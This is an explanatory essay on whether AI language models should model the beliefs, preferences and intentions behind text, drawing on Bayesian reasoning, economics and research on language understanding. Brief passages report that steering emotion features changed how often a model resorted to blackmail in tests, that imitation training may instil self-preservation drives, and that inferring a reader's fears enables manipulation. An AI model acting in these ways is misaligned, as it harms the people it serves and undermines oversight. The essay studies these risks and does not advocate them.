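# Should AI language models represent the beliefs, preferences and intentions behind human text?

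## What does it mean to model the causes of language?

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. People wrote the text it learns from because they believed things, wanted things, and intended to affect a reader. AI researchers, linguists, philosophers and economists all have a stake in whether an ideal AI system should represent those beliefs, preferences and intentions, or only the words they produced. They disagree about whether present systems already do this, whether it can be done from text, and whether it would be safe.

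The causes of a text are the facts, beliefs, preferences and intentions that led someone to write it. A diner might use the same word, "excellent", to describe a restaurant because the food was good, because she loves garlic, because she wants the place to stay open, or because the owner paid her fifty dollars.

### Predicting the next word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability. Training repeats these steps over an enormous body of text.

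*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The average over all tokens is the loss, and lower is better. The calculation uses only these probabilities and makes no reference to chocolate or the person who likes it.

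This stage, pre-training, is still the foundation of the field. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the other methods in use mostly make use of the results of training a predictor on a very large body of data. The predictors also keep getting better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In a later stage, post-training, developers turn the predictor into an AI assistant by adjusting it to give the kind of replies they want in a dialogue.

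A system could in principle predict text well in two ways. It could rely on surface statistics, meaning regularities in which words follow which, without reference to why anyone wrote them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a long list of correlations that contains no causal model of what produced the sequence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case in 1981, a machine that answers every possible question by fetching a reply that a large team wrote in advance. Alternatively, the system could work out what process is producing the text and predict from that.

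### From beliefs to words

For human writing, the process runs through a mind. A standard simple picture of it is the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed to explain how people plan. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applies it to the text that language models train on and writes it as three steps, each a random draw:

1. A writer with beliefs B and desires D comes from some population: (B, D) ~ p(B, D).
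2. Given those beliefs and desires, the writer forms an intention I: I ~ p(I | B, D).
3. The intention yields an utterance U: U ~ p(U | I).

The vertical bar means "given". A belief can be a set of probabilities over the ways the world might be, and a desire can be a ranking of the ways it might turn out. The intention in step 2 is communicative, meaning the effect the writer wants the text to have on a reader. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and such intentions, so this account of writing matters to the dispute over what a text-only system can learn.

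Training supplies only U. What the predictor approximates is the overall distribution of utterances,

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I),

where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led to those words. The minds are in the formula, but the summing removes them from the answer. B, D and I are latent variables: quantities that nobody observes directly and that one has to infer from what they influence.

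Andreas admits that this is just one simplified theory of why people write. Emotion also shapes text. People write some things with no particular intention, and automated processes produce text with no intention behind it.

### Reasoning back to the cause

Bayes' rule is the method for getting from a visible effect to a hidden cause. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

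P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability of H after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose half the restaurants in a town are good, and 80% of the town's reviewers are sincere. A sincere reviewer writes "excellent" with probability 0.7 about a good restaurant and 0.1 about a bad one. The other 20% take money from the owner and write "excellent" with probability 0.9 whether the restaurant is good or bad. When a reader sees "excellent" in a review, there are four possible explanations, because the restaurant may be good or bad and the reviewer may be sincere or paid.

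| Restaurant | Reviewer | How common the pairing is | Chance of "excellent" | Product | Product if 60% are paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Sincere | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Good | Paid | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Bad | Sincere | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Bad | Paid | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.50 | 0.70 |

One word changes the reader's estimates of both the food and the reviewer. The two rows with a good restaurant contribute 0.37 of the total 0.50, so the chance that the restaurant is good is 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74. The two rows with a paid reviewer contribute 0.18, so the chance that the reviewer was paid is 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36, up from 0.20.

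If bribery spreads and the paid share rises to 60%, someone who knows the causes can recompute the last column by changing one number. The chance that a restaurant called "excellent" is good falls to 0.41 / 0.70, or about 0.59, not much better than the 0.50 the reader started with.

Someone who knows only word frequencies knows that "excellent" appears in half of all reviews, but cannot predict how an increase in bribery will change that figure. They have to wait for new reviews, which will show that it has risen to 70%. The new figure also has more than one possible explanation. "Excellent" would also appear in 70% of reviews if the paid share had stayed at 20% and the cooking had improved until about 92% of restaurants were good. In that case, a restaurant described as "excellent" in a review would be 97% likely to be good.

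Real text predictors use far more than the frequency of single words. Suppose a reviewer has written "excellent" once and starts on a different restaurant. The chance of a second "excellent" rises from 0.50 to 0.58, because the first one made it likelier that this reviewer takes money. If a different person reviews the same restaurant, the chance is 0.62, because the first review made it likelier that the food is good. A predictor that ignores these patterns scores worse, so training for prediction alone already rewards a network for having internal features that function as "takes money" and "good food". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues more generally that inferring a speaker's persona, which it defines as the traits, values and style that persist across that speaker's documents, can make their text easier to predict.

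### Three things one could model

That gives three possible targets, and arguments about language models often slide from one to another.

Under one standard, a language model only has to match the distribution of text, p(U), which is what the training score measures. A large enough table of frequencies would meet this standard as well as a system that knew the writers' beliefs, preferences and intentions.

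Another is for the model to encode the causes implicitly, as a by-product of prediction. In a toy example, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author: one believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 ten-proposition articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average value for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned which beliefs occur together in a single author, even though the encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent.

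The effect also occurs when the hidden variable is not a mind. Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position on the board from the network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. When they altered that activity to match a different board, the network predicted different moves. Both experiments use small closed worlds where the researcher can check the hidden variable exactly, whereas nobody can look up the true intention behind a forum post.

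There is also a theoretical argument that learning to predict text must lead a model to represent its causes. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) treats each message as the product of one hidden intention and calls a message ε-ambiguous if a reader could identify that intention with probability at least 1 − ε. It then proves that a perfect predictor's reply probabilities differ by at most ε from those of someone who knew the intention. This guarantee is strong for clear messages but much weaker for the messages where motives matter most. On reading "excellent", the reader gives 0.64 to a sincere reviewer and 0.36 to a paid one, so if the reviewer was in fact paid, ε is 0.64 and the guarantee is very weak. The theorem also concerns only outputs, so an immense lookup table with the right probabilities would satisfy it too.

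The remaining target is to model the causes explicitly by naming the variables, writing down how they produce words, and estimating their probabilities. The restaurant table is a model of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists have built such models of behaviour for decades. These structural models estimate the preferences that led people to act as they did, whereas reduced-form models summarise what people did. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour offers few clues about what a much lower tax would do. Economists there estimated what car buyers want and then computed what they would do under tax rates that the country had never tried. As in the bribery example, this meant changing one number in the model and required no new data.

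Implicit and explicit models can make identical predictions but differ in how easily a person can inspect and correct them. Anyone can find the share of paid reviewers in the table and correct it. In a trained network, a researcher has to search for whatever plays the same role, and may find only something similar. Andreas describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews in which a single unit tracked whether a review was positive. That unit predicted ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network had never been given any ratings. It encodes the attitude a reviewer meant to express. A paid reviewer means to express the same attitude as a delighted one, so the unit presumably wouldn't help tell them apart.

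### Representing a motive, having it, acting on it

Inferring that a reviewer wants the owner's money does not make a system want money. This is obvious with a detective but easy to forget with a language model, because the same network that infers motives also produces text that sounds motivated.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. A model that had only been pre-trained continued the story, and ended it with David giving her a lukewarm reference. The three researchers hold that writing this requires a model of what both characters believe and want. They infer this from what the task seems to require, but the network may have relied partly on stock plots about office rivalry. Even if they are right, the ambition belongs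 to David rather than the network. They distinguish the network, which is something like an author, from the characters it writes, including the Assistant that users talk to. Andreas makes the same distinction in his toy case, where the network can imitate an A-type author on command without being one.

Testing whether a model has beliefs of its own requires a different kind of test. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infers a single number from a model's answers, treats it as a degree of belief, and checks whether it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. For highly capable models, it does. These models have beliefs in the thin sense that describing them as having beliefs helps predict their behaviour. The test doesn't show whether they represent anything about the beliefs of the people whose text they were trained on.

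A system that infers what someone wants could help them get it, hinder them, or only report it. Which of these it should do is a question of ethics and design, and measuring the system's accuracy won't answer it. For example, a review site that detects a paid reviewer could delete the review, label it, or sell an advertisement to the owner of the reviewed business.

In current networks, representing a mental state is not fully separate from acting on it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They found internal patterns for emotion concepts such as "blissful" and "hostile", which probably help the model predict what people will write. They also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating,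 as is done for chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. Patterns of this kind also affected how often the model resorted to blackmail in tests. These results show that a representation of an emotion can affect behavior, though Sofroniew and colleagues stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar effect for character. After further training on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant took on some of those characters' traits, although the stories gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

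### Where people disagree

Some researchers think that language models learn to represent the causes of text by learning to predict it. In their view, a network has to model what a person believes and wants in order to predict that person well enough, so better predictors will contain better models of minds without anyone designing them. Marks and colleagues lean toward this view, as does Jiang. Andreas is more guarded. The models he surveyed in 2022 captured only narrow aspects of belief and intention, and often failed even at those.

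Other researchers want AI systems to model the causes of language explicitly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system called Scientist AI that would treat what people say as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy. They propose this partly for safety. They argue that training a network to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives too, including self-preservation, in ways that its developers did not choose and cannot easily see.

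How much anyone can recover about the causes depends a good deal on the data, and with some data no method can recover them. Rawat and Rust describe this problem for preferences, where many different reward functions (numerical descriptions of what an agent wants) can account for exactly the same behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that narrowing them down takes further assumptions or data from additional environments. The same problem arises in the restaurant town. Imagine a second town where nobody takes money but diners are careless, and write "excellent" about 74% of good restaurants and 26% of bad ones. If every reviewer writes only once, the reviews in the two towns are statistically identical, so no amount of reading will reveal which town has the bribery. If reviewers write repeatedly, the bribery can be detected, because one "excellent" from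 a reviewer predicts another from the same reviewer only in the town where some reviewers take bribes.

A final view is that AI systems should not model beliefs, preferences and intentions at all. A system that can infer what a reader fears or longs for is better placed to manipulate that reader, and a system that represents a goal can also come to act on it. Andreas himself warns that better ways of setting the goals a model simulates could make deliberate misuse worse. But if learning to predict text already produces representations of its causes, developers could avoid them only by training worse predictors or by finding and removing the representations afterwards.

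## What could a model of the causes do that a model of the text could not?

### Forecasting a change with no precedent

One reason to model causes is to forecast the effects of a change with no precedent, such as a deep cut in Denmark's car tax. *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) estimated Danish buyers' preferences from nearly 39 million observations of changes in car ownership. In its simulations, Denmark could increase its total tax revenue by cutting the tax on new cars. If it also raised the fuel tax, more people would own cars, and the cars would be newer, but people would drive less and emit less carbon dioxide. Rawat and Rust add that most citizens would be better off. A summary of past purchases can't support that last conclusion at any tax rate, because it doesn't estimate what people want.

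Rust co-wrote both papers, and the results are simulations. The model fits past data well, but a good summary of past behaviour would too. The forecast also depends on the assumptions that buyers choose rationally and that their preferences stay the same when the tax changes. Rawat and Rust accept that a summary is sometimes enough. If past taxes had varied widely, an economist could treat the tax rate as one more input and estimate its effect directly. Modelling preferences therefore helps most with changes unlike anything in the data.

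Rawat and Rust's largest example is Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how researchers at Google used inverse reinforcement learning to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. This method searches for a reward function that would make the observed routes good choices. The function they found has 360 million parameters (adjustable numbers), nearly all of them scores for individual stretches of road. Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

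"Quality" here means exact agreement with the route the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in certain cities, it rose from about 45% to 56%. They measured these gains against a hand-tuned system that seeks the fastest route, with added penalties for things like U-turns. They did not compare the inferred preferences with a system trained to copy drivers' turns, and the test trips came from the same two weeks as the training trips. The headline figure therefore shows that inferred preferences predict ordinary behaviour fairly well, but it provides little evidence of how well they predict behaviour under new conditions.

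The clearer advantage is that the same preferences work for any destination. A system that copies turns has to learn what people do at each junction on the way to each possible destination, in a network with about 200 million road segments. If a system instead represents drivers' preferences as a score for each segment, an ordinary search algorithm can use those scores to find the best route to any destination.

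An inferred cause is useful under new conditions only if it is the right cause, though, and some of the scores are not preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private property because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave that stretch a large positive reward to compensate for the error. Anyone reading the scores would think drivers especially liked the road. If somebody closed the gate, the model would presumably keep sending drivers there.

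Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant to imitate a demonstrated way of walking, then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely. When it was given a reward function inferred by a different method, it could develop a new crawling gait. It still had to learn the movements, but the reward function gave it a goal. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only when chance plays no role and the goal depends on where the agent ends up, not on what it does to get there. Rawat and Rust note that economic problems rarely meet these conditions.

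### True answers and popular answers

A system that learns from what people write will also learn their mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly probable given the training text. Learning that text better should make imitative falsehoods more common, though it would make some other errors less likely. For example, when they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643. A model that had learned its training text better would be more likely to get this right.

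To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One was what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from the smallest version of GPT-3 was only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The answer from the largest was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family, and the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. They had dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so some of the remaining failures may have had other causes, such as odd phrasing.

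Andreas uses the same experiment to argue that language models can represent a writer's goals. GPT-3 answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt revealed any answers. Andreas suggests that the model could distinguish true answers from false ones to some extent, and produced one or the other according to the kind of author it was simulating.

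However, Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as a truthful answer. Even with the Professor Smith prompt, only 21% of answers were both true and informative, and the choice of prompt had no significant effect on that share. The professor prompt mostly made the model's answers more noncommittal. The model still responded to a description of an author, but this is weak evidence that it already encoded the true answers and had not been producing them.

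By January 2025 the trend with size had reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) found that the most capable models now often scored highest. They judged that the strongest model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Scores also seemed to improve with size in models that had only been pre-trained, but these models still scored well below finished assistants of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement.

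By 2026 the test had become less informative. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple set of rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, report that current models approach the human baseline on the new version. But they could also pick the true answer 68.9% of the time without the question, using only six surface features, such as the number of negations and the length of the answer. This doesn't prove that language models rely on such cues. Evans and colleagues found that models performed similarly on the old and new versions, so the models probably hadn't been exploiting the original flaw much. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that models' internal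 representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

The prediction that better text predictors would repeat popular errors more often has not held up, possibly because a better predictor is also better at recognising when a well-informed person is likely to be answering. Post-training then pushes the model further toward the answers such a person would give. Neither step requires an explicit model of why people write what they do.

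A better argument from truth concerns evidence. Suppose people learn from their parents that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and would repeat it just as often whether or not it was true. Hearing the saying is then equally likely either way, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the probability that the saying is true, however many people repeat it. A million independent reports from people who had broken mirrors and kept track of their luck would change that probability. The same sentence could be equally common in both cases, so only a system that represents why people say it can tell how strong the evidence is. Post-training can correct a model about mirrors because the trainers know the answer, but it helps less when the trainers share the mistake.

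### Doing better than the people observed

A perfect copy of a chess player makes the same mistakes as the player. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that a machine that assumes people always choose the best way to get what they want will infer that someone who makes a losing move wanted to lose.

A machine that allows for mistakes can do better. Suppose that one player in 1,000 wants to lose, and that such a player would make a certain terrible move 90% of the time. A player who wants to win makes it 5% of the time. After seeing the move, the machine should put the probability that the player wanted to lose at

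(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018,

or just under 2%. It can then help the player win, which neither a perfect copy of the player nor a machine that took the blunder as a preference would do.

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues mainly against machines with a fixed objective. He thinks designers have very little chance of writing down everything people care about, and that a powerful machine pursuing an incomplete objective could be catastrophic. He would instead have machines pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain about what those objectives are. Machines would learn about these objectives from people's choices, requests and commands, and from what people leave undone.

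The formal version is an assistance game, in which a person knows the reward function and a robot tries to maximise it without knowing it. One result is that an uncertain robot has no incentive to prevent the person from switching it off. Suppose the robot assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person stops the plan exactly when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains by deferring because the person has information it lacks. It would gain nothing if it were already certain the plan was good, and it might lose if the person often stopped good plans.

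A system can sometimes outperform people without inferring their objectives. Rawat and Rust point out that chess programs reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But they also quote a remark that nobody knows the right reward function for training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Russell's argument applies best to tasks like these, where people can recognise a good result but can't specify it in advance.

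These tasks are also harder than the chess example suggests. The calculation above relied on knowing that almost everyone plays to win, and on a figure for how often they blunder. Without such knowledge, the same behaviour could come from a strange preference or an ordinary mistake, and whether any method can tell them apart is a separate problem. The machines in Russell's proposal must also act on the objectives they infer.

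### What adaptable agents must have learned

Any system that copes with changing conditions may need to have learned what causes what in its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much worse its decisions are on average than the best possible ones. If regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to the environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction is more accurate when regret is lower. A causal model shows which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to calculate what would happen if someone changed one of them.

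One of their examples, a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment, shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. The numbers here are invented. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have an infection, and 180 of those have a fever. Of the 800 without the infection, 80 have a fever. The doctor orders a test when the chance of infection is above 10%. She normally doesn't test the 740 patients without a fever, because only 20 of them, or 2.7%, are infected. In her new ward, some patients have taken a drug that removes fever. She knows what share took it, but she has no data from the ward.

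| Share who took the drug | Chance that a patient without fever is infected, if infection causes fever | The same chance, if fever causes infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The original records fit both causal models equally well. If infection causes fever, the drug hides infections, and the doctor should start testing patients without a fever once about 35% of the ward has taken it. If fever caused infection, the drug would prevent infections, and she should never test patients without a fever. Her decisions therefore show which model she is using, and the point at which she starts testing gives information about the probabilities. The proof likewise presents an agent with different mixtures of changes and finds the mixtures at which its decision flips.

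The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well under every "local intervention", meaning a change to a variable that doesn't depend on the values of the others, and under every mixture of such changes.
- It knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know here it would also need for unknown changes.
- Its decision must not affect the environment on which its payoff depends. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.
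- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the result can fail in a few finely balanced cases.

A language model trained on a fixed body of text meets the third assumption, because predicting the next word doesn't change what the writer wrote. The first assumption is the problem, because the relevant variables include writers' beliefs, preferences and intentions, and the training score measures prediction only for the mix of writers that produced the text. It doesn't test what the model would predict if, for example, every paid reviewer became honest overnight. The theorem shows that a predictor that predicted well under all such changes must have learned the causes, but it doesn't show that any actual predictor can do so.

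Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives a system an incentive to learn causes. Text from different countries, decades and professions offers something like this variety. But Richens and Everitt also stress that no training method can produce a causal model that the data don't determine. For example, no one could tell from the doctor's original records whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection without some further assumption.

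A sequel replaces new environments with new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. An observer can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

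√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 for sequences of 51 subgoals and 0.03 for sequences of 501. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned a good deal about how its environment works. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities fairly accurately, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

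This theorem applies less directly to text because it assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. Writers' minds are hidden, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables. An AI assistant that completes long tasks is more like the agents in the theorem than a pure text predictor is, but its users' minds are also hidden from it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) discusses theorems of this kind for decisions under uncertainty.

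The sequel also proves that an agent whose goals extend only one step ahead need not have learned any of these probabilities. This result doesn't directly apply to language models, even though they learn to predict one token at a time, because the agents in the theorem choose actions, whereas a language model outputs probabilities for what comes next. A perfect predictor of text contains a model of how text continues, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it also contains a model of the people who wrote it.

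### The reply from perfect prediction

The best reply to all these arguments is that a perfect predictor of text would already have to use the causes. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to infer something about what else a person who believed this would believe. A perfect predictor would make every inference of this kind that improved its predictions. Its probabilities would match those of a correct model of writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, so nobody could tell the two apart by comparing their predictions of more text from the same source.

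A user could also describe new conditions in words, for example by asking the predictor to continue an economist's report on what would happen if Denmark halved its tax on new cars. To predict a competent report, the predictor would have to work out roughly what a competent economist would calculate. Economists publish their methods, so a good enough predictor of economics papers should be able to do economics. On this view, the Danish study shows that understanding causes is useful, but not that a text predictor lacks that understanding.

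This reply is largely right about what a perfect predictor could do, but such a predictor estimates what a person would write, which may not be true. Its continuation is the report that an economist would probably write, including any mistakes economists tend to make. Likewise, if someone asks it why a reviewer praised a restaurant, it will give the explanation that a person would probably write. That explanation may well be true when motives are obvious, but when people conceal their motives, the usual explanation differs from the true one. A model that explicitly represents the causes can give a probability for the motive itself, although that probability will be only as good as the model's assumptions.

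The reply is weaker when conditions change. Perfect prediction of existing text determines a system's answers only for text from the same source. Both causal models in the fever example predict the original records perfectly, but one is wrong about the drug. Similarly, a text predictor might rely on a substitute for the writer's motive that predicts existing text equally well but fails when writers' circumstances change. More varied data would rule out many such substitutes, but not necessarily all.

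Current language models are also far from perfect at predicting the results of changes. *From Word to World* (2025) tested them as simulators of text-based environments by having them predict the state that would follow each action. They did well overall, but their robustness depended on how much of the relevant behaviour the training data covered and how closely the test resembled that data. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that language models can identify the next state more than 75% of the time, but rarely exceed 65% when they have to plan a whole procedure, because errors accumulate from step to step. These tests concern objects and web pages, but a forecast of how people would respond to a new law or incentive has to get their minds right as well.

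According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), language models get better at predicting the consequences of actions when developers train them explicitly on records of interactions. This partly supports the reply, since the remedy is more prediction on better data, without anyone writing down the causes by hand. Rawat and Rust's point about taxes also applies here. A summary of behaviour can be enough if past conditions varied widely, and people have written text under very varied conditions. An explicit model of the causes may therefore add little for most everyday questions. It should help most with motives that people hide and with situations that nobody has yet written about.

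## Can the causes be learned from text alone?

A text predictor can use the causes of text only if it can learn about them, and its training data contains only words. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that learning about these causes from words alone is impossible. Much of the later work on the question is a reply to them.

### The argument from form

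Bender and Koller call the words themselves "form". They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention that people can use e to convey. A listener understands an expression when she works out i from e. Bender and Koller also recognise a standing meaning, which stays the same across uses. "It's cold in here" has one standing meaning, though one speaker may use it to complain about the heating and another to get somebody to shut the window.

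The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intentions.
2. A language model's training data contains expressions but no intentions.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that contains only one side of it.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Premise 1 is a definition that suits this question well, because intentions are among the causes of text. Premise 2 is true of pre-training on plain text. Bender and Koller support premise 3 mainly with thought experiments.

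In the best known of these, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus can only reply as B did to similar messages, for example by praising the idea. Later, A writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

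As a forecast about computers, this turned out to be wrong, since language models could give decent advice on both subjects by 2023. That doesn't settle much, because their training text discusses levers, rope and bears at length, whereas the islanders' messages presumably didn't. Many fluent English speakers couldn't design a catapult either, so the story partly tests experience rather than understanding.

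Their example about the programming language Java is cleaner. Someone trains a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is "ridiculous" and say that this is their point, because the code alone doesn't include information about how to execute it. In a similar example, a model learns from English text and, separately, from a large set of unlabelled photos. It then has to say how many dogs in a new photo are jumping.

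They also cite research on how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room, but not from television or radio. Although these findings are good evidence about children, they tell us little about a machine that reads more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

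The argument applies only to systems trained on plain text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photos, or with records of whether a conversation succeeded. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that developers now routinely add a signal of this kind after pre-training, namely human judgments about which replies are better. The argument therefore covers the pre-trained predictors but not the finished assistants.

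A language model could represent a writer's communicative intentions without having any of its own, so the argument is also separate from the debate about whether language models mean anything by what they produce. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) belongs to that debate. It quotes a 2025 work by Bender and Hanna, which holds that these models manipulate form "with neither understanding nor communicative intent", and argues against that view.

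### Inferring what nobody observed

Premise 3 is false as a general rule, because people often learn about things they never observe by looking at their effects. In the restaurant town, no review mentions money, but a reviewer who writes "excellent" once is more likely to write it again. This pattern shows that some reviewers praise more freely than others. It doesn't show why, because the pattern would be the same if the owners' cousins wrote the reviews out of loyalty. Text can therefore show that a hidden variable exists and how it affects the words, without showing what the variable is.

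Andreas trained a network on a toy encyclopedia in which equal numbers of authors believe proposition set A, set B or both. After the network had processed five propositions of an unlabelled article, its internal state revealed the author's type with 98% accuracy.

That is about as well as anyone could do. If the two sets are equally large and share no propositions, an author who believes both will start an article with five propositions from the same set one time in 16. Even an ideal reader will then mistake that author for an A-type or a B-type. Such articles make up about 2% of the encyclopedia.

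The network also used what it had inferred about authors when generating text. When it generated articles freely in Andreas's experiment, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an author who believes both. A predictor that ignored authorship would have mixed the two sets in nearly every article.

So a network can learn about a hidden variable that its training data never mentions. But this variable is a belief only because Andreas describes it as one. A printer that assembled articles from three templates could have produced exactly the same encyclopedia, and the network would have learned the same thing.

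*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes an experiment close to the Java example. Jin and Rinard trained a model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. Each program came after five examples of the grid at the start and at the end, but the training text never showed the grid in between. Given new examples, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. As it wrote, small classifiers could predict from its internal activity where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best classifier averaged about 82% over these three features.

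The model might have stored only the program's text, and the classifier might have computed the robot's position from it. To check this, Jin and Rinard assigned different meanings to the same commands and trained new classifiers to predict the robot's position under those meanings. If the model had stored only the text, the new classifiers should have done as well as the original, but they did worse.

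Bender and Koller could reply that the starting and finishing grids are more than form. They had already discussed a similar objection, that the Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, which are short checks stating what a piece of code should return for a given input. They conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Jin and Rinard's model was a standard network that learned to predict the next token and had no such equipment, although its examples always appeared in the same tidy format.

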